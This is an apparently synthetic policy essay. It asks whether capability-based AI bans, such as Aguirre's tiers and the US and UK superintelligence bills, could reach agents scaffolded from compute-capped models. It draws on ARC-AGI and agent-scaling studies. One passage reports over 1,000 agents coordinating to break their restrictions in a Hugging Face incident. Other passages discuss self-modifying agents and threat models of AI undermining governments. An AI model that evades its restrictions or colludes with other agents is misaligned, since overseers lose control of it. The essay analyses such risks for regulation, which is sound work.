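# Whether capability-based definitions can prohibit AI agents assembled from capped models

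## The proposed ban and the agents it would have to reach

Proposals to restrain advanced artificial intelligence (AI) use two kinds of legal limit. A compute cap limits how much computation a developer may use to train a model, or an operator to run a system. A capability-based definition identifies a prohibited system by what it can do, regardless of what it consists of or what it cost to train. The clearest proposal that uses both is *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, shares the aim and proposes a treaty to halt dangerous advances. No public source shows a hard cap or a ban of this kind in force anywhere,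 so the dispute is about drafting and enforcement.

The two limits have mostly identified the same systems, because the most capable models have also used the most computation. They differ when someone uses ordinary software to join several models, each within the cap, into a system that can do more than any one of them. A ban defined by capability ought to cover that system, but it is much less clear whether it would in practice.

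### Models, scaffolds and agents

A model here is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training means adjusting the weights until the network scores well on some task. Inference means running the finished network. Both use computation, which is measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), while running speed is measured in FLOP per second. Aguirre estimated that training the leading models of early 2025 took roughly 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, and that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2 × 10^25.

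On its own, a model of this sort produces text and stops. Aguirre compares it to a person who has to produce words at a fixed rate, without pausing to think or using tools. Developers address this limitation with a scaffold, which is software that gives the model memory, tools, repeated calls and a plan. A very simple scaffold has one copy of a model check another copy's work. In Aguirre's slightly more complex example, a system generates several solutions to a mathematics problem, a second copy checks each one, and a third writes up the result. Other scaffolds let the model search the web, edit documents or run programs, and feed the results back to it for the next step.

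Many AI systems are passive, supplying information for a person to act on, while agents take actions themselves. Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out steps without human direction or approval. An assembled agent combines one or more models with a scaffold to pursue goals over many steps.

A limit on the computation used to train models need not limit such agents, because writing a scaffold or calling a model ten thousand times can add capability without adding any training computation. Aguirre reports that at least some abilities rise as a system uses more computation when it runs. He estimates that o3, an OpenAI model, used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle of a reasoning test called ARC-AGI, where scores also depend on the scaffold. A training cap sets no limit on what the whole agent can do, though it does limit how good the components can be, and poor components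 may never add up to a formidable agent.

### What Aguirre proposes

Aguirre defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the intersection of high autonomy, high generality (breadth and adaptability) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A self-driving car has high autonomy but lacks high generality. "Full" AGI would have all three at or above the level of top human experts. The classification applies to whole systems as well as bare models. For example, the table of terms in Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* lists "a tooled and scaffolded O3" as a possible case of expert-level general AI.

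In *How to not build AGI*, Keep the Future Human proposes four legal measures under the heading "Key provisions of a Gate closure": reporting of computation, hard caps on it, stricter liability, and a licensing system. The caps would start at 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for running, and regulators could adjust both. In March 2025, the training cap was higher than the computation used to train any existing model.

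Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* lay out five risk tiers for the licensing system. In the table, a "safety case" is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its use.

| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one of them | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
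| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | The authority's approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees bounded risk, plus controllability, a kill switch that nobody can remove, and more |
| RT-4 | Also above 10^27 FLOP for training or 10^20 FLOP per second for running | Prohibited | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap |

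Only RT-4 is a flat prohibition, and its trigger includes computation. The capability-based definition by itself triggers RT-3, which requires permission. The difference may be small in practice, because a kill switch that nobody can remove looks nearly impossible in software that its owner can alter at will. If so, RT-3 would effectively ban anything a private person assembled.

The definition of strong autonomy matters most for assembled agents. It covers a system that performs many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, and also one that "can easily be made to perform" them. The second part is a readiness clause, meaning that it extends the definition to things that someone can easily turn into the banned thing. Read literally, the clause could cover a bare model if a suitable scaffold can be downloaded for free. But the appendix names GPT-4 as an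 example of a system *without* strong autonomy, although hobbyists had been running GPT-4 inside an agent scaffold called AutoGPT since 2023. This is probably because those agents worked badly, so nobody could "easily" make GPT-4 do long tasks well. If so, a model's legal status depends on the quality of the available scaffolds, and it can change after release without any change to the model.

Aguirre would start with liability because he thinks legislation on licensing may take too long. Anyone who creates or operates an advanced system that is highly autonomous, general and capable would face strict liability, which means responsibility for harm without proof of fault. Aguirre expects that companies exposed to it would probably not build full AGI until they could make it trustworthy. A developer who meets any one of several safe harbours would face only ordinary fault-based liability. A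 system qualifies if it is weak, narrow or passive, or if it comes with strong guarantees of safety and control. It also qualifies if the developer trained it and runs it below a compute threshold, which Aguirre would set at least ten times lower than the caps. Credible estimates of the computation are enough to show this, and nobody has to examine what the system can do.

### Counting the computation

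Aguirre's rule for what counts towards the cap is unusually thorough. It counts the "compute causal graph" of an AI system's output, which is the set of all earlier computations that could have changed that output: running the model, training it and preparing its data. If some of that data came from another AI model, the count includes that model's computations too, and so on, stopping only where a human made a significant change to the input. The total for a distilled model (a small model trained on the outputs of a larger one) therefore includes the larger model's training as well as its own. Trial models that human developers discarded do not count.

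The appendix derives three quantities from the graph. Training Compute is the total computation that went into one neural network. Output Compute is the total computation that went into one output, across all the networks involved and including their training. The Inference Compute Rate is the computation used to produce the next output, divided by the time between outputs.

Aguirre's proposal leaves unclear whether the training cap applies to each network in an agent or to all of them together. When he first describes the caps in the chapter, the training cap applies to what goes into "a neural network", so it covers an agent's networks separately, whereas the running cap applies to a whole AI system "of connected neural networks and other software". The tier table also applies the training cap to a "model". But the key provisions apply the 10^27 limit to the total computation behind any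 model output, which on the appendix's definitions means the sum over all the networks. A legislature would have to choose between a limit per network and a limit on the sum. A developer could escape the first, but not the second, by splitting one large training run among several specialised models.

In Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, Aguirre recommends composite systems of AI models and conventional software whose workings people can follow. No component would be close to AGI, but the whole would be highly general and capable, and it would stay under strict human control. He cites earlier designs by Eric Drexler and by David Dalrymple and others, and he sees it as an advantage of compute limits that they make this modular approach more practical than one giant network. The limits would also make it easier for people with no interest in human control to build from small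 parts. The recommended system and the forbidden one can thus contain the same models and differ in how far humans direct and approve the steps. Aguirre notes that it may be hard to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

### The example agent

Suppose someone downloads three different open-weight models, each trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, about one and a half times as much as GPT-4. Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, they include some of the most powerful systems in the world, and by Epoch AI's index the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. A scaffold joins the three models, keeps a long-term memory for them and gives them tools. The whole system runs on one server with eight H100 chips,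 a common Nvidia processor for AI. Aguirre equates about 1,000 of these chips with 10^18 FLOP per second, so eight deliver about 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second. That is within the range of 10^15 to 10^16 at which, by his very rough estimate, a model handles text as fast as a person does.

The table compares the hypothetical example agent with each numerical limit in the proposal, assuming the safe harbour is exactly a tenth of the caps. The agent's description does not establish how capable it is.

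| Limit | Level | Example agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap, per network | 10^27 FLOP | 3 × 10^25 | 33 times under |
| Training cap, summed | 10^27 FLOP | 9 × 10^25 | 11 times under |
| Running cap | 10^20 FLOP/s | 8 × 10^15 | 12,500 times under |
| Safe harbour, training, summed | 10^26 FLOP | 9 × 10^25 | 1.1 times under |
| Safe harbour, running | 10^19 FLOP/s | 8 × 10^15 | 1,250 times under |
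| Reporting threshold, training | 10^25 FLOP | 3 × 10^25 per model | 3 times over |
| Reporting threshold, running | 10^18 FLOP/s | 8 × 10^15 | 125 times under |

The agent is far below both caps, and no plausible change to the accounting alters that. The agent's own past work belongs in the causal graph because memory carries it forward, but a year of continuous running adds only about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, so the total would take some 3,600 years to reach 10^27. More copies of the same three models add no training computation, since the copies share one history. Distillation could matter more, but if all three models had learned from one larger teacher, the teacher's training would have to exceed 9 × 10^26 FLOP to put the agent over the cap.

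The running cap leaves even more room because it limits a system's speed, not the difficulty of the tasks it can complete. At 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second, an owner willing to wait between 35 hours and two weeks could still run the computation that o3 used on a single ARC-AGI puzzle. Aguirre's caps are meant to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and limiting speed is sensible for that purpose. He calls compute limits a "somewhat blunt tool" and accepts that, unless they are quite low, they are unlikely to stop AGI powerful enough to cause serious disruption.

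The accounting method does matter for the safe harbour. Counted separately, each model is well below 10^26 FLOP. Together, the three are only 10^25 FLOP below it, and including a single teacher model the size of GPT-4 would add twice that. The assembler may be unable to find out whether a teacher was used. Developers often publish too little to calculate training computation directly, and in its survey of large models Epoch AI had to infer the figure for several from their benchmark scores. A legislature could also set the threshold lower than a tenth of the cap. But at a tenth, and without distillation, the safe harbour covers the example agent whether its models are counted separately or together, whatever the agent can do.

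Under RT-3, by contrast, if the agent is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence, it needs the authority's approval before anyone may train or deploy it, however little computation it uses. The same agent can therefore be exempt from strict liability because it uses little computation, yet subject to the strictest licensing short of prohibition because it is capable. Aguirre wants the liability rules in place before the licensing system is ready, so until then the exemption would apply without the licensing requirement, though a judge could still halt a clearly dangerous activity.

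A regulator might instead target the component models. Their developers would have to report training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and a model strong in both generality and intelligence would need an approved safety case under RT-2 before release. Aguirre would not exempt open-weight models and would have regulators assume that users will remove any safeguard they can. Intervening here would be easiest because developers are few and identifiable. But it would work only for models not yet released, and only if the reviewer foresees what other people will build with them.

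Models trained under a fixed compute cap also become more capable over time, which helps anyone assembling agents from them. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general models followed the same path, which is uncertain, then in a little under four years 3 × 10^25 FLOP would be enough to train a model that now takes 10^27. Regulators could lower the cap in response, but it would then cover more and more ordinary hardware. Aguirre, in *How can we ensure AI safety going forward?*, concedes that compute-based rules "won't work forever", and the 2025 essay anticipates that a regime based on risk or capability may have to replace them.

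Whether the ban covers the example agent therefore depends almost entirely on the capability-based definition. Legislators have begun to write such definitions into bills. Could one of them cover an agent assembled from capped models?

There are four reasons to doubt that the ban could reach agents assembled from capped models. First, software is easy to copy. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Aguirre grants that people copy AI software everywhere and that nobody can stop them. He relies instead on control of the chips, which is little help against an agent that needs only eight. Second, autonomy is hard to measure, and the usual measure, the length of task that a model can complete, varies with the method used. Third, the assembler may be a hobbyist, whereas Aguirre's scheme depends on the cooperation of a handful of large companies. Its strict liability also exempts "end users",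 and it is unclear whether that term includes a person who downloads three models and combines them at home. Fourth, courts may read the definition narrowly, so that a phrase like "can easily be made to perform" covers less than its drafters intended.

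## ARC-AGI scores: what assembly adds to a model

If an assembled agent could do little more than the best model inside it, a compute cap would restrain agents almost as well as it restrains models. Some of the clearest measurements of how much assembly adds come from ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests run by the ARC Prize Foundation. The foundation publishes scores for models and for systems that others have built around them.

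Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, with two guesses allowed. According to the Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about five minutes per puzzle on average. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player must explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The score depends on how few moves the player needs compared with people. People can solve all the games, but the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

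### A solver built from three commercial models

In February 2026, Johan Land, an independent researcher who had not trained any model, held the highest verified score on ARC-AGI-2, at 72.9%. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes software that calls three existing models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Preview and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

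For each puzzle, the software requests up to 29 separate attempts. Some requests present the grids as text, some as a slightly distorted picture, and others ask for a program that carries out the transformation. No attempt has access to the others, because Land wanted them to differ. If the early attempts agree, the software stops to save money. Otherwise it makes three more calls to GPT-5.2, which act as judges. Each judge receives all the attempts with their reasoning and ranks the two answers most likely to be right. The software gives two points to a first choice and one to a second, then submits the two grids with the most points. On one puzzle, 12 attempts gave one wrong answer and 8 gave another, but the judges still picked the only correct attempt.

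Alone, GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% at $1.90 a puzzle and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.40. Land's snapshot of the leaderboard has no entry for Gemini 3 Preview by itself, and the 54.0% he lists for "Gemini 3 Pro" belongs to a system that another developer, Poetiq, built around the model. The solver beat GPT-5.2, its best measured component, by 20 percentage points. It cost $38.99 a puzzle, about 20 times as much as GPT-5.2 alone, though Land attributes part of that to failed calls that the software had to repeat. In his own run on the public puzzles, the solver scored 76.1% at $19.69. An owner willing to wait could get the same accuracy under a running cap by generating the 29 attempts one after another.

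Most of the gain seems to come from making many attempts. By Land's figures for the public puzzles, a simple majority vote among the attempts would have solved about 120 of the 167 test grids, and the judges raised that to 128. The benefit of combining three different models is less clear, because GPT-5.2 supplied 21 of the 29 attempts, Gemini seven and Claude only one, and Land did not rerun the system with a model removed. A full run costs about $2,400, and each of his headline scores comes from a single run.

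Land's figures also suggest a limit to what this kind of assembly can do. The pool of attempts contained a correct answer for 144 of the 167 grids. For the other 23, the judges combined flawed attempts into a correct answer only once. The solver was mostly finding and selecting answers that its models could already produce some of the time. This made it much more reliable, which matters a great deal for a law based on what a system can do. But the result is weak evidence that a scaffold can supply an ability that all the component models lack.

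### One model in two harnesses

A scaffold can change a score just as much without any additional models. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model, the Foundation published the model's scores on ARC-AGI-3 in two harnesses, the benchmark makers' word for scaffolds. The table gives the results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it answers.

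| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Difference in points | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
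| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The two harnesses differ in what they preserve between moves. In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction to summarize long conversations. With this better memory, Astra scored higher with its reasoning effort set to "none" than at the maximum setting in the Standard harness.

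ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the comparable figure because the Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter tests how well a model performs with the features its own developer designed for it. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports on Astra mixed them up, comparing its 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness.

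In July, OpenAI had already criticized the Standard harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but its explanation is plausible, and ARC Prize's own runs with Astra point the same way.

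One could describe the 37 points between Astra's two best scores as capability that the Provider Adapter added. OpenAI would presumably say that the Standard harness took away a memory the model was trained to use. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so both scores depend on the harness as well as the model.

A regulator who tests a model before release only in a minimal scaffold may badly underestimate what other people will get out of it. A readiness clause, such as Aguirre's "can easily be made to perform", is meant to address this. The clause would be simple to apply to the Provider Adapter, which uses documented features that any developer can switch on. Land's solver is a harder case because it took one person several months to build with help from AI coding tools, which does not sound easy. But Land has published the code, so the next person needs far less time.

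Models may also take over some of the work of building a scaffold. ARC Prize ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and execute code. Astra produced its own tools for each game, including search algorithms, planners and stored notes. For a maze with moving guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

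### A million steps with a small model

Land's solver and the Astra runs used leading models, but what a scaffold can do with weaker models matters more for a ban on agents assembled from capped models. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models that try to write out a whole solution in one go usually manage five or six disks but fail almost completely with more.

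Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without special training in reasoning. Their scaffold prompts the model for one move per call, giving it the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position. The scaffold discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format, because these often come from confused reasoning. It repeats the call until one answer is three votes ahead of every other, then goes on to the next move. The system completed all the moves without an error.

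The arithmetic of voting explains how this is possible. Suppose that a single call gives the right move with probability *p*, and that all the wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case. The probability that the right move is the first to get *k* votes ahead is

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*).

The system has to succeed at every step, so its chance of completing a task of *s* steps is this figure raised to the power *s*. Suppose the model makes one error in a thousand calls, roughly the rate that Meyerson and colleagues report for answers of ordinary length. Without voting, it would make about a thousand errors over the whole puzzle. With a required lead of two votes, the chance of a perfect run is about 35%, and with a lead of three it is 99.9%. A task a thousand times longer would need a lead of only four for the same odds. The required lead grows with the logarithm of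 the number of steps, so the total cost rises only slightly faster than the length of the task.

This impressive result suggests that small errors will not always stop weak models from completing long tasks. Meyerson and colleagues estimated that an open-weight model, gpt-oss-20B, would solve the puzzle more cheaply, though they did not run it on the full version. But the puzzle suits the method unusually well. The experimenters supplied the strategy, every step has one correct answer, and the position of the disks contains all the information needed for the next call. They say that they tested execution but not insight, by which they mean deciding how to approach a problem. A short conventional program could also have solved the puzzle.

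Voting also works only when the right answer is more common than any wrong one. On the hardest ARC-AGI-2 puzzles it often isn't, which is why Land used judges. If 20 attempts are split between two wrong answers and only one attempt is correct, adding more votes makes a wrong answer more certain to win. Real projects probably contain some steps where voting works and some where it fails, and a few failures could be enough to ruin a long project.

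Meyerson and colleagues nevertheless conclude that today's models have "just about all the raw intelligence needed" to build superintelligent systems by assembly, which their experiment does not come close to showing. They also argue that such systems would be safer than ever larger models, because each call has a narrow purpose and people can inspect it separately. This argument is close to Aguirre's own case for modular systems, and it depends on someone inspecting the calls.

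### When more agents do worse

Adding agents can also lower performance. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked independently and software joined their outputs. In the second, a coordinating agent directed the others. In the third, the agents debated as equals, and the fourth combined coordination with discussion. The study covered nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks, for 260 combinations in all. Each team had the same tools as the single agent and about the same total computation.

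The results varied widely with the task. On financial analysis, single agents succeeded 34.9% of the time on average and teams with a coordinator 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. Different agents could study company filings, news and operations in parallel, and the coordinator could then combine their findings. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, single agents succeeded 56.8% of the time and independent teams 17.0%, a relative loss of 70%. The best kind of team reached only 34.6%. Making an object in the game takes a few steps in a fixed order, and the teams used much of their budget on dividing the work and exchanging messages. On repairing real software, all four kinds of team did slightly worse than one agent. Across all the results, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, in relative terms.

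Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds at about 45% of the tasks. This threshold is at best a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explains only 37% of the variation in results on combinations held out from the fitting, and two of the six task sets had just 20 tasks per combination.

Supporters of a compute cap should take little comfort from these failures, for two reasons. First, the single agents in the study already had scaffolds, with tools and repeated calls, so the study compared one kind of assembled agent with another. Second, Kim and colleagues held computation fixed to isolate the effect of teamwork, but an assembler can use more. Land's solver gained 20 points over a model that already scored above 45%, at about 20 times the cost. The study does undermine the idea that connecting more models automatically adds capability.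 The assembler has to find a design that suits the task, and a general agent would need one that suits many tasks.

### From puzzles to capped parts

None of these experiments shows that someone could build a general autonomous agent from capped models. Land's solver and the Astra runs depended on frontier models trained without a legal cap. Neither Land nor ARC Prize reports the training computation, so some of those models may still fall below Aguirre's 10^27 FLOP cap. But scores from the strongest models available are poor evidence about the example agent, whose three models used only 3 × 10^25 FLOP each. The million-step experiment did use a small model, but the model was given the strategy in advance.

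The tasks are narrow too. Land's solver takes no actions in the world and carries nothing over between puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to autonomy because the player must discover the goal, but each game is closed and allows at most seven kinds of move. ARC Prize notes that the games do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. ARC Prize also does not claim that Astra is AGI. Measures of autonomy use longer, more realistic work, but they have their own difficulties.

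The scores also don't rule out making such an agent from capped parts. Scaffolding may improve a weaker model's score by a larger proportion, because a model near the top of the scale has less room to improve. OpenAI's two settings, for example, almost tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. For the example agent, we can say only that the scaffold will probably make it noticeably better than its best model on tasks where someone can check the steps or compare many attempts. The scaffold will probably add little on tasks that need an idea none of its models can produce.

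### Better training as a rival explanation

Agents built from capped models could also become more capable without a better scaffold, because growing algorithmic efficiency improves the models under a fixed cap over time. Better data, network designs and training procedures achieve the same performance with less training computation.

ARC-AGI's history shows how much methods can matter. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, yet the best scores on the original ARC-AGI stayed at around 34%. In the 2024 contest, test-time training, which briefly retrains a model on the puzzle it is trying to solve, produced a score of 53.5%. A team from Nvidia won the 2025 contest with 24% on ARC-AGI-2, using test-time training, large numbers of artificial puzzles and a model with only four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers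 in the network). Its score was far below Land's, but the model was much smaller than the ones he used.

ARC-AGI-3 scores show the separate effects of changing the model and changing the scaffold, or harness. In the Standard harness, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%. Keeping Astra and changing the harness raised it to 99.9%. On this test, the new model mattered at least as much as the new harness, although the gain from the harness could not have been much larger because the maximum score is 100%.

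The gain from a new model also mixes several possible causes. Astra may have had better training methods, more training computation, or practice on similar games. ARC Prize suspects that models had something like practice for its two earlier tests. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the correct colour code for ARC-AGI puzzles although the prompt had not mentioned it. To isolate algorithmic efficiency, a researcher would need to train models with equal computation, using older and newer methods, and run them all in the same scaffold. None of these studies did that, so they provide no rate of algorithmic improvement to compare with the uncertain one that Aguirre borrows from image recognition.

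Land expects the advantage of any fixed scaffold over its best model to shrink as models improve, and he reports that newer models had already narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost. If he is right, one model in a simple loop will later be able to do some of what now requires an elaborate assembly.

Better training methods reach the public through developers, so a regulator can respond by lowering the cap for future models. But anyone can build a better scaffold, and it also improves models that people have already downloaded, which no new cap can affect. A capability-based definition covers both kinds of gain, but it must specify the scaffold in which an examiner tests the system, or at least how much effort the examiner should put into finding a good one. If a statute had set its threshold at 80% on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would have been legal in one scaffold and banned in the other.

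## Three bills that define the banned system by what it can do

Lawmakers in Washington and London have proposed three bills that define superintelligence by what a system can do. None is close to becoming law, but their wording matters because legislators borrow definitions from one another, as the sponsors of one of these bills already have.

The oldest of the three is U.S. Senate bill S.2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Senate's commerce committee. Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, still listed that referral as the latest action in June 2026.

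Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. The bill had no number that day, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

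The British bill began as a draft by ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* credits a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, with helping to write it. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill on 8 September 2026, according to *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, by ControlAI's Miotti. It is a Private Member's Bill, which means an individual MP proposed it rather than the government, and such bills rarely pass. Its second reading, the first full debate, is due on 13 November, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* expects the bill to get little further. More than 70 MPs and peers have asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it. The government replied that a ban is not the right approach, Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban,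 No 10 says no*.

### Hawley and Blumenthal: a definition without a ban

S.2938 defines artificial superintelligence as AI that "exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit" all three of a set of characteristics. The AI can "enable" a device or software to (1) work well on its own for long stretches, in open-ended settings and towards broad goals, (2) match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, and (3) "potentially exhibit the capacity" to modify its own functions in ways that could plausibly escape human control.

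The word "enable" suits assembled agents well. A model enables the other software in an agent to act, so the definition could cover both the whole agent and the bare model inside it, without anyone having to decide which one is the real system.

But meeting the definition has no legal consequences. S.2938 would have the Department of Energy study whether AI systems could reach superintelligence and draw up options for preventing or managing it, including nationalization. Developers of "advanced" systems, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, must join a federal testing programme and hand over code, data and model weights on request. A developer who refuses, or who deploys a system without complying, faces a fine of at least $1 million a day. The Secretary of Energy may propose a different definition of "advanced", presumably including one based on capability, but it takes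 effect only if Congress approves it.

Each of the example agent's three models used 3 × 10^25 FLOP in training, well below the threshold. S.2938 doesn't specify whether the training compute of several models in one system is added together. If it is, the agent's total of 9 × 10^25 FLOP is still just under the threshold, but a fourth model of the same size would put it over, so a single download could make the agent regulated.

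S.2938 defines an AI "system" as "a particular model, program, or tool". The example agent is arguably one program, since a single scaffold runs it. But the phrase fits badly with the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, over 1,000 OpenAI agents exchanged messages and coordinated to break their restrictions. No particular agent did what the group did. Under federal law, a singular noun normally also covers several things unless the context indicates otherwise, and the word "particular" probably does indicate otherwise.

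The bill's definition of a developer is much broader, covering anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. If the example agent qualified as advanced, its assembler would be a developer, and so would a later owner who wrote none of it, though purely private use might not meet the commerce requirement. The suppliers of the three models would have no obligations under S.2938, because each model alone is under the threshold and the bill has no rule about supplying parts.

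### Sanders and Casar: a ban with a borrowed definition

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar dated 3 September, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it equals or surpasses people in cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or "can easily be modified" to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. The bill would prohibit any person or entity from developing or deploying such a system.

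This bill takes its test of cognitive performance almost word for word from S.2938, but the test covers far more because a system no longer has to be capable of autonomy and self-modification as well. The bill also changes "most domains" to "a broad range". Commercial chatbots arguably already match ordinary people across a broad range of tasks, so a prosecutor could claim that banned systems are already on sale.

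Perhaps for that reason, the sponsors' press release of 23 September is narrower. As reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, it describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains" and does not mention easy modification. The change in wording may be a real narrowing or only shorthand. A court would apply the full text of the bill, which the sponsors released the same day, rather than a summary.

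If the readiness clause survives, much depends on whether adding a scaffold to a model counts as having "modified" it, since the model's weights stay the same. The question does not arise under S.2938, which refers to what the AI can "enable", or under Aguirre's wording, "can easily be made to perform". The summary of 3 September has neither phrase, so the publisher of a bare model could argue that adding software around it is not modification. The assembler could not argue this, because the finished agent exhibits its capabilities without further modification. If scaffolding does count as modification, the clause could cover the bare model too, as Aguirre's could, and its publisher would have developed a banned system. The dispute would then be over what counts as "easily", as it is over "readily" in American gun law.

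The penalties apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the ban or the bill's temporary pause on advanced AI development. Individuals face up to 20 years in prison, and companies face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty". The word "circumvent" helps against a company that splits one large project into several small models to escape the pause, but it helps less against a hobbyist who joined three models found online without intending to evade the law.

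The example agent is probably more exposed to a separate ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. An agent whose owner lets it edit its own scaffold can modify its own functions almost by definition. If a single characteristic is enough, many ordinary coding agents might be illegal. Casar told reporters that the bill is aimed at "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds more advanced versions of itself without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. That describes far fewer systems, and the statute would need wording that distinguishes recursive self-improvement from other self-modification.

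### The British bill: power over the state

ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligent system as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain authorities (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police). The definition does not mention human performance or autonomy. The bill that Sobel introduced has a nearly identical definition, as quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*. Other clauses may have changed since ControlAI's draft, which dates from May 2026 or earlier.

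The draft defines an "AI system" as any system that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance. The definition does not depend on training computation or the number of models, so the example agent is plainly an AI system. A coordinated group of agents might be one too. Miotti describes superintelligence as "swarms of fully autonomous AI systems", which suggests that ControlAI had groups in mind.

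Nobody would expect three models of this size on a single server to neutralise the British army, so the example agent is almost certainly not superintelligent under this definition. The draft could still affect it through three kinds of precursor:

- **Resources** are measurable inputs to building superintelligence. The minister must list computing capacity on chips made for AI, and may add others. Large suppliers must keep a register of their customers, how much capacity each one gets and, if known, what it is for.
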